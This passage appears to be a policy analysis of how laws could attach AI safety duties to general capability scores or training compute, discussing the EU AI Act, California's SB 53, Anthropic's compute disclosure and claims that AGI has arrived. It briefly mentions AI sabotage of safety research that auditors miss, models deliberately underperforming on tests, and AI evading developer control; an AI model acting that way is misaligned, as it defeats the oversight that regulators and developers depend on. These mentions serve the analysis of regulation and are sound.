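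The zeros for memory storage are the most striking result. GPT-5 could solve calculus problems but had no appreciable ability to retain what it learned from one day to the next. Developers partly work around this by giving a model long records of earlier work, and they reduce its factual errors by letting it search the web. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and doesn't count them as the real ability. But an employer might not mind the difference if an AI agent that reads its own notes each morning does the job as well as one that remembers. A law based on the score would have to specify whether abilities that depend on such workarounds count towards it.

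"A Definition of AGI" said in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026 its website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although several generations of stronger models had come out. Whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65% or 90% would depend on who graded them.

### Weights, tests and people who would fail

The paper acknowledges that equal weights are a choice. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 51%. If memory storage were left out, the score would be 63%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but proposes a measure of generality that gives half the weight to sensing and movement, so a system without either could never score above 50%.

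Aguilera Briones accepts that the underlying theory is well tested and that an AI company can't rewrite it to suit itself. But the theory doesn't settle how to adapt human tests for machines, what memory aids to allow or how to add up the results. Whoever makes those decisions should disclose them. The definition also leaves out autonomous action and doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted. A model that answers every question perfectly might therefore get the same score as one that can run a business for a month.

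The comparison with a well-educated adult is also stricter than it sounds. According to the paper, 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, which a college degree does not guarantee. Many graduates have forgotten their calculus or can't keep a beat, so they would score below 100%.

A deeper problem with borrowing the theory is that it groups abilities by how they correlate in people, and they may correlate differently in AI. In 2025 it was normal for an AI model to be able to do calculus but not remember a conversation from that morning, a combination that in a person would probably mean a brain injury.

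### How the Epoch index works

Epoch AI's index starts from whatever benchmark results exist. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that a single number describes each model's capability and another describes each benchmark's difficulty. The predicted score is

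score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 1, a harder one has a difficulty of 2, and α is 2 for both. An older model scores 73% on the easy benchmark and a newer model scores 73% on the hard one. Neither model has been tested on the other benchmark. Since σ(1) is about 0.73 and α is 2, each model's capability must be half a unit above the difficulty of its benchmark, which gives 1.5 for the older model and 2.5 for the newer one. The formula predicts that the older model would score about 27% on the hard benchmark.

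Nobody knows the benchmarks' difficulties in advance, so a computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. Benchmarks can be placed on the same scale because some models took several of them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark.

This simple method works rather well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in results. *Messier* (2026) applied a similar method to a separate collection of test results and ranked 74 models in much the same order as Epoch AI, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean identical rankings).

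### What a point means

The formula determines only the relative differences between models, so the index needs two reference points. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score has no meaning by itself, and a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130. When the index came out, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the software tasks AI could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person.

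*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that task length is easier to interpret than the index, but the index can combine many more kinds of test because it doesn't need to tie them to any real-world quantity. Legislators using the index would therefore have to choose a threshold without being able to say what a model at that threshold can do. Epoch AI's index page would help somewhat, since it converts each value into expected scores on individual benchmarks.

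The index also reports scores to two decimal places, although they are uncertain by several points. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Claude Fable 5 first with a score of 162.48 and a 90% interval from 159.33 to 165.76. The leading models had been gaining about 14 points a year, so that interval spans about five and a half months of progress. Four models scored above 160, but all four intervals extended below it. If a duty began at 160, the developer of each model could argue that it hadn't clearly reached the threshold.

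A model's score can also change after release, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive. A developer could release a model that scores 159.8 and see its score rise to 160.2 a month later without changing the model. A law could avoid this by freezing the calculation on a certain date, but the benchmarks in a frozen index would gradually become too easy.

A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score, so Epoch AI cannot score a model whose developer keeps it for internal use and publishes no results. A version of the index used in law would need compulsory testing before release, or even before internal use.

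### How much one general factor explains

The index would fit badly if models' abilities were unrelated, so its good fit suggests that those abilities share some general factor. Researchers can measure that factor directly by finding the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. In people, the equivalent sum usually captures 40–60% of the variation across mental tests.

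*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, all of them written tests of knowledge, mathematics or programming. An earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found about 66% among 591 models on twelve benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a broader set of tests, including computer use, vision and games, and found that the main factor explained about half. The samples and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but it makes sense that the share would fall as the tests become more varied.

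The second factor in Epoch AI's data was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's models scored highest and OpenAI's lowest, probably because the two companies had trained their models for different things.

Much of the general factor may reflect the passage of time. Shoe size predicts vocabulary among children of all ages, because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but it is nearly useless for predicting vocabulary among eight-year-olds. Similarly, among models released from 2023 to 2025, those good at mathematics are also good at programming, because newer models are better at both. A regulator mostly needs to compare the leading models of a single year, and the general factor may be less useful for that.

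Krakauer split the models by release date. On a set of four benchmarks, the main factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. We would expect such a fall if companies had started to specialise, but the later group contained only four models, so this is weak evidence at most.

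### Which model would each rule stop?

Even with perfect tests, the choice of how to combine the results can determine which models face a duty. Take two invented models:

| | Even | Uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 55 | 95 |
| Mathematics | 65 | 90 |
| Programming | 60 | 95 |
| Long-term memory | 60 | 5 |
| Vision | 60 | 15 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **60** | **60** |
| **Geometric mean** | **60** | **36** |
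| **Minimum** | **55** | **5** |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five scores, so a single very low score lowers it sharply. The minimum is the score for the weakest ability.

Suppose a law bans the release of any model that scores 50 or more. If the score is an arithmetic mean, the law blocks both models. If it is a geometric mean or the minimum, the law blocks only Even, although Uneven is far better at programming and so probably more dangerous if used for hacking. A law that instead banned any model whose highest score was 90 or more would block Uneven and allow Even.

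Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, nevertheless makes a good case for penalising uneven profiles. He wants to measure how close a system is to general intelligence, and an average lets a high score in mathematics make up for having no memory. Hendrycks and his co-authors likewise warn that their own total could be misleading. A system scoring 90% with no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile.

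Fourati uses a family of averages. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, each member of the family is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, weak abilities count for more. It approaches the geometric mean as p nears 0, becomes the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the minimum as p heads towards minus infinity. His final score is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%, instead of the 27% and 58% that he gets from ordinary averages. (His figure for GPT-5 is one point above the one in the current version of *A Definition of AGI*.)

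Fourati supports the lower figures by noting that GPT-5 scored roughly 10–18%, depending on the version, on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. This is fairly weak support, because 24% on one test needn't mean the same as 24% on another.

His measure has a technical problem that would matter a great deal in a law. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. GPT-5's geometric mean is then 16%, but it would be about 39% if he had used one hundredth, even though nobody can measure the difference between those two memory scores.

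Penalizing weak spots can also leave less time for warning, because one engineering advance could push a model past a threshold that had seemed years away. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage score rises from 0% to 30% while its other scores stay the same. Its ordinary average would rise from 58% to 61%, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

A developer could also easily avoid the threshold on purpose. Hearing is one of the ten abilities, so releasing a model that processes no sound would keep the minimum at zero forever, without reducing the model's ability in hacking or chemistry. With the ordinary average, leaving out sound would lower the score by at most ten points.

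Penalising weak spots makes more sense for loss of control, where such gaps may lower the risk. Unrelated abilities, such as remembering rhythms, don't affect the risk of an attack that takes one skill.

### Hacking

An average could still work as a trigger if dangerous skills rose closely in step with it. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't assume this, and say that AI that can engineer a pandemic, AI that can attack critical infrastructure and AI that can do all of AI research by itself could arrive before or after AGI.

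The best evidence concerns hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate cyber index, which mostly measures how well models exploit known software flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

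A general score might also have flagged Mythos Preview. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3* reports that the model scored above the usual trend on Anthropic's own version of the general index, which adds unpublished benchmarks.

General scores were less informative about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. It scored 161.06 on the general index, two points below the trend for its release date and below Claude Fable 5, which was a month older. The difference is within the margin of error, so on this index it looked like an ordinary leading model. But Epoch AI found that it was far above the earlier trend on the cyber index. A regulator watching only the general index would have had no reason to examine the model more closely.

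OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model that met its "Critical" cyber threshold, got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on a widely used browser component, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's improvement in general ability was less clear. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* described Astra as performing similarly to Sol on the Intelligence Index, a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra six points ahead of Sol and level with Claude Fable 5.1. If OODA Loop's description is right, a trigger based on a jump in general ability would have missed Astra.

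Hacking ability can also rise between two versions of the same model. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, while the April version was much stronger. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tests whether models can carry out long attacks on simulated company networks. The later version completed one simulation in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. A score based on the early version would therefore have been out of date before the model was widely known.

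### Biology and research

There is less evidence on biology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites research in which leading models outperformed experts with doctorates at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. That research came out in April 2025, four months before GPT-5, which was scored at 57% of the way to AGI. If help with protocols is a fair sign of danger, a biological safeguard triggered only at 100% would have been late.

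This doesn't show how closely biological skill follows general ability. A model might surpass the experts at 50% because the two rise together, in which case a threshold of 40% would work. To find out, researchers would need general and biological scores for many models, including results of weapons tests that developers have good reason to keep private.

General scores do better for AI research. Ho and colleagues found that their measure of capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the length of software tasks that models could complete. A typical single benchmark accounted for 62%, so combining tests helped. But software tasks are only part of research, and the models were released over several years, so some of the agreement again reflects newer models being better in general.

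*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports a test closer to research itself, in which ten models predicted the results of six experiments. Their skill at this had a correlation of 0.51 with their scores on Epoch AI's index, or 0.86 without GPT-6 Astra. Even with a correlation of 0.86, someone guessing a model's skill from its index score would typically still be wrong by about half as much as someone who guessed the average every time. With a correlation of 0.51, the index score would reduce the error by only about a seventh.

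### What happens when developers specialise

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why models' abilities rise together. In what it calls the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want them all and developers pay to train each one.

Benchmark results would look much the same in both worlds, but a trigger based on a general score would work better in the deep world. There, no company could build an expert hacking model without also raising the model's general score. In the contingent world, a company or a government could spend its whole budget on training a model to hack while barely raising its general score. Epoch AI warns that its index may give such a specialist a low score.

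General capability probably explains some, but not all, of a model's skill at particular tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the general index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be wasteful if general improvement brought the same skills anyway. That spending isn't conclusive evidence, because training in one field may also help in others.

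A regulator could allow for specialist models by setting the general threshold lower. If a model's general score is on trend but its hacking ability is seven months ahead, as Mythos Preview's was on the cyber index, the threshold would have to be about eight points lower to catch it in time, assuming scores rise 14 points a year. Covering a lead of thirteen months would take a cut of fifteen points. In Epoch AI's September data, lowering a threshold from 160 to 152 would have raised the number of models it covered from four to 34. Most of the 30 extra models probably had no special talent for hacking, but their developers would still have had to pay for the safeguards.

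## Laws that attach duties to general capability or to training compute

Legislators who want to regulate the most capable AI models have mostly avoided general capability scores. The European Union, California and New York instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. Their legal thresholds range from 10²³ to 10²⁶ floating-point operations. A developer can estimate training compute before the model exists, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in capability.

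The EU's AI Act comes closest to using a general milestone. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, but general-purpose models according to their capabilities. For example, a program that sorts job applications faces strict rules because employers use it to choose people, while the model behind a chatbot faces separate rules because it can do many different things.

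### The EU's test for generality

Under the AI Act, which became law in 2024, a model is "general-purpose" if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This threshold is much lower than AGI, and any ordinary chatbot meets it. The developer must then document the model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

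The definition contains no numbers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a rough test, because officials concluded that they could not feasibly list the capabilities a general model must have. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video.

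Training a model with a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on a large amount of data takes about 10²³ operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. At that rate, 10²³ operations would train a billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens.

A model above the threshold, such as one trained with 10²⁴ operations, is not general-purpose if all it can do well is transcribe speech, and a model below it can still count if it is unusually versatile. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission first proposed 10²². The Commission raised the figure because its examples of smaller models came from universities and research non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover. The threshold therefore reflects whom the Commission wanted to regulate as well as where it thought generality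 begins.

### The EU's test for systemic risk

Much heavier duties apply to a general-purpose model with "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce any risks the tests reveal. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million.

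A model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that they do unless the developer shows otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a developer must notify officials within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold. Companies reserve computing power before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run starts. That could give officials months of notice, which few of the triggers proposed elsewhere would.

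A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot avoid these duties by citing its safeguards, because the Commission holds that a model with safeguards still poses the risks. This rule is sensible because a developer could otherwise cite untested safeguards to avoid having to test them.

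The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Springflod's *Annex XIII* (2024) reproduces the seven criteria that it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related figures such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
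- results on benchmarks and other tests, including tests of autonomy and of learning new tasks
- reach in the EU market, which the law treats as high once 10,000 registered businesses have access
- the number of registered end users

Nearly all of these criteria concern general ability or popularity. Only the mention of biological sequences as a type of input or output comes close to addressing a particular danger. A model that could only design toxins would probably fall outside these rules altogether, because it would not be general-purpose.

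"The most advanced models" is also a moving standard, since the Commission expects the required level of capability to change over time. Suppose a model released in 2026 can help an amateur make a nerve agent. By 2029 it may be far behind the leading models, and its developer could argue that it no longer belongs in the category, although its advice would be just as dangerous. A moving standard makes more sense for diffuse risks, because the newest and most capable models are a reasonable place to look for such risks.

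### Frontier models in American law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's higher figure, to define the "frontier" models that their safety duties cover, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. California's count includes both the original training run and later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success). California reserves the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

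SB 53 has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model. California's technology department can recommend a new definition each year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt it.

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which defines superintelligence as AI that can pursue broad objectives on its own for long periods, match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The bill would require federal testing of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer would not have to work out whether its model met that definition. One purpose of the testing programme would be to find out how close AI was to superintelligence.

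| Law or bill | Models covered | Operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Those with significant generality | More than 10²³, as a guide | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training material |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Those that match the most advanced | More than 10²⁵, or designation by the Commission | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
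| California's SB 53 | Frontier models | More than 10²⁶ | Safety information at release and incident reports, plus a published safety framework from large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier models | 10²⁶ | Safety duties similar to California's |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | "Advanced" AI systems | More than 10²⁶ | Federal testing before deployment |

### Why lawmakers count operations

*Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, part of the Act's official explanation, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" of a model's capabilities. It also says that people may understand a model's full capabilities better only after its release, which is too late for a trigger.

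Counting training compute also costs little. A start-up that has used 10²¹ operations knows it is far below every threshold without paying for any tests. A model also can't change its compute figure by deliberately doing badly, which is a real worry with capability tests. The developer could still lie about the number, but its chips and electricity bills would leave evidence.

### How compute and capability drift apart

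A fixed compute threshold becomes a less accurate measure of capability as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, abilities that took 10²⁵ operations in late 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²³ (10²⁵/27) three years later. That is far below the systemic-risk threshold and not much above the compute figure in the Commission's test for a general-purpose model.

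Computing power also gets cheaper and developers use more of it, so more models exceed the threshold even though they are far from the most advanced. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. An old threshold can therefore cover too many models while missing important ones.

The growth of training after the initial run adds to the problem. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) criticised frontier AI laws for assuming that better models come from bigger initial training runs, when companies were turning to methods such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. European and Californian rules count later training but not the computation used when customers run the model, so a model's training compute stays the same however long it reasons about a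 problem.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its general index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the previous two years. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. We would expect this if developers had found a cheaper way to increase capability than larger initial training runs, but the timing doesn't establish the cause.

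### Anthropic's disclosure

Companies usually keep their training compute secret, so for years outsiders could only estimate how well the thresholds worked. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave them much better evidence by disclosing that most of the Claude models released that year were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some with far fewer. The models below 10²⁶ included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report in Chinese.

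Anthropic had not expected this. Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), said the company told him in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger.

The figure includes later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter on the post pointed out that Anthropic's strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, American law still covers the best Claude models but not the next tier down. Models in that lower tier could matter a lot, because they are cheaper to run and a developer might release them with less scrutiny.

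McCandlish also said that relying only on the 10²⁶ figure left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. This is hard to check because the models belonged to OpenAI, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data. But it is plausible, since a model needs no particular amount of training compute to break into someone else's computers.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further the same day. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations on one model, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. If he is right, the American threshold could eventually miss all of an efficient company's leading models. He considers a model's error in predicting text a much better guide to its ability.

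Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal more credible, although claiming to be efficient is also good advertising before a share sale.

In Europe, by contrast, the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it set above 10²⁵ to spare their own companies. If the EU had raised it to 10²⁶, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below it, and the Commission would have had to designate them as systemic-risk models one at a time.

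The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note in February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave the systemic-risk criteria low priority. By April the Commission had not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the text as of 27 July, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. Part of the difficulty is that raising the threshold leaves out more strong, efficient models, while lowering it covers more ordinary ones.

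### When all AI is "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" across US federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter noted that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged.

"Superintelligence" had usually meant a machine far more capable than the cleverest people. Under the new usage, "Super Intelligence" also includes a program that reads postcodes on envelopes. Every system already qualifies, so the term can no longer mark a milestone.

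If a later statute banned agencies from using "super intelligence" without the approval of Congress but didn't define the term, officials could read it as covering every chatbot in government or nothing that yet exists, and both readings would have some support. The new usage also undermines the main advantage of a general milestone, which is that the public can understand it. Voters who have heard for a year that the tax office uses "Super Intelligence" may not be alarmed to learn that a company is about to build a superintelligence.

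On the same day, six companies signed an accord with the same name. Its commitments include internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but the White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation (Open Magazine, 2026, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

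The accord's duties apply to the companies that signed it, on a timetable set by calendar dates. Despite the accord's name, the duties aren't triggered by anyone building a superintelligence. Reuters reported in December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

A separate federal framework lets the government examine leading models before release. An executive order in June called for access up to 30 days in advance. The framework is voluntary and expressly disclaims any power to approve releases, according to Constantin (*OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell which models it is meant to cover.

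Officials have sometimes gone beyond asking. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare. Officials who choose models one at a time can respond to a danger that no threshold covers. But developers can't prepare for conditions that officials haven't published, and the public can't tell whether officials ignored a model because it was safe or because its developer had political connections in Washington.

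### Choosing whom to examine

The European and Californian laws first use a broad measure to decide who is covered, and then address specific dangers. SB 53 requires safety frameworks to address catastrophic risks, defined as certain kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These incidents include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks by AI without meaningful human oversight, and AI evading its developer's control. The EU's code of practice for developers of systemic-risk models similarly lists weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

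This division of work is good because a mistake at the first stage is much less serious than one at the second. If a harmless model passes 10²⁵ operations, its developer has to pay for some tests and write some reports, but doesn't have to withdraw the model. A general measure can therefore be quite crude and still be useful, if lawmakers set the threshold low enough to catch nearly every dangerous model. On McCandlish's evidence, a threshold of 10²⁶ is too high to do that.

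The second stage needs people who can do the testing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in July 2026. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right and the unit doesn't grow, it will have three to nine covered models per staff member by the end of 2028. It would then have to rely mostly on what developers told it. The tests are also becoming less informative in at least one important field. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

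The timing of the Commission's powers is another weak point. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Constantin reports that its powers begin only once a model is on the market. If Constantin is right, officials could use the months of warning from a compute threshold to read documents but not to run their own tests.

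The Act is even harder to apply to models that stay inside a company. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that developers cannot assume such models are out of scope, and the Commission treats internal use as in scope when it is essential to a product or service for others. But the Act's definition excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. The Act might therefore not cover a model used only to design its successor, although automated research is one of the dangers for which early warning matters most.

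Lawmakers could address some of this by measuring a company's total compute instead of the compute used for each model. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This rule would cover a company that used 10²⁷ operations on experiments to train one excellent model with 5 × 10²⁵, along with any model it kept for itself. It would still miss a small company that copied the resulting method with little compute, so regulators would also need the power to designate individual models, as the Commission can.

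## The AGI declaration of September 2026 and the argument that AGI is not a milestone

None of these laws attaches a duty to AGI. In May 2025 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published the essay *AGI is not a milestone* in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that if a company declares it has built AGI, under whatever definition, businesses, governments and safety researchers have no reason to do anything differently. Sixteen months later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI had arrived, which provided a rough test of their claim.

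### The case against the milestone

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, because people often compare the race for AGI to the Manhattan Project. The bomb was a good milestone because its explosion was unmistakable and its use helped to end a war quickly and reshaped world politics. They expect AGI to have no visible moment of success and no immediate effect.

Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about visibility come from the definitions of AGI. Some definitions, including OpenAI's charter by their account, are based on AI's effects on the world. Whether an AI outperforms people at most paid work depends on how society organises the work as well as on the AI. For example, an AI can't replace a medical researcher unless people let it run large experiments on human subjects, which they shouldn't and won't, however clever it is. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call it a "category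 error" to test a system alone in a laboratory against this kind of definition.

Other definitions require humanlike internal workings, such as a grasp of cause and effect. These workings are hard to observe, and researchers keep building systems that pass the behavioural tests without them. The most common definitions use benchmark scores, which developers can raise without making a system much more useful.

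The essay describes a hypothetical successor to o3, an OpenAI model of the time that could search the web and run code. If asked to play chess, the successor would download a chess program and beat everyone. By using tools like this, it might meet several definitions of AGI and still be unable to learn a new skill from experience.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect the effects of AGI to be gradual because adoption will take decades, as it did with electric motors in American factories. Even during the industrial revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year. Workers would meanwhile move to tasks that machines had not yet taken over. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that a country gains more from using AI well than from inventing it a few months before its rivals, since hundreds of thousands of people have the skills to build AI and the knowledge therefore spreads quickly.

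Catastrophe is the obvious exception. To address it, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish capability, which is what a system can do when given a task, from power, which is what its surroundings allow it to change. A model may be able to write an excellent attack program, but people decide whether to connect the model to the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan think most companies will want to keep people in charge, and that regulation can give the others a reason to do so. They therefore see no level of capability at which control becomes impossible.

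If "AGI is not a milestone" is right, people could recognise AGI only in hindsight, if at all, because nobody can know a system's effects on the day of its release. The essay argues against a government crash programme to build AGI, partly because nobody would know when the programme had succeeded. It also argues that export controls that keep China a few months behind have little value, and that governments should help people adopt AI productively and safely.

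"AGI is not a milestone" overstated its claim that a declaration of AGI has no implications for businesses. In May 2025, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still gave such a declaration legal effects, so it had implications for at least one very large business. Those effects came from the contract rather than from the technology itself, but the same is true of any trigger, because people decide what consequences to attach to it.

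### What Brockman, Altman and Huang claimed

Brockman made his claim on 3 September 2026, at a press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra. He suggested that people might come to see the model as the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified, Constantin reported. Brockman had once predicted a single big moment but now thought that AGI had come in bits and pieces, according to Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026).

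This is quite close to what Kapoor and Narayanan predicted. Brockman had spent years trying to build AGI, knew far more about Astra than any outsider and believed AGI had arrived. But he couldn't point to the moment it happened, and he expected people to settle the date in retrospect.

A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman, the company's president, replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger (the Microsoft clause had ended in April) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks that Siegler quotes. NDTV noted that OpenAI's official documents on Astra cover its abilities, safety measures and cyber risks but do not declare AGI. Brockman had therefore given a personal opinion rather than a company declaration.

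On 7 September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that AGI had arrived with Astra. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that Sam Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast shortly before, though he also thought it was "sort of" here, or at least close. When the interviewer asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, Altman said it would have no significance.

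All three men had money at stake, since OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and Nvidia is one of its major partners. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, agreed with Altman's description of the term but told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. He was also confident that someone could find a trivial task that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

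### Holding Astra against the proposed tests

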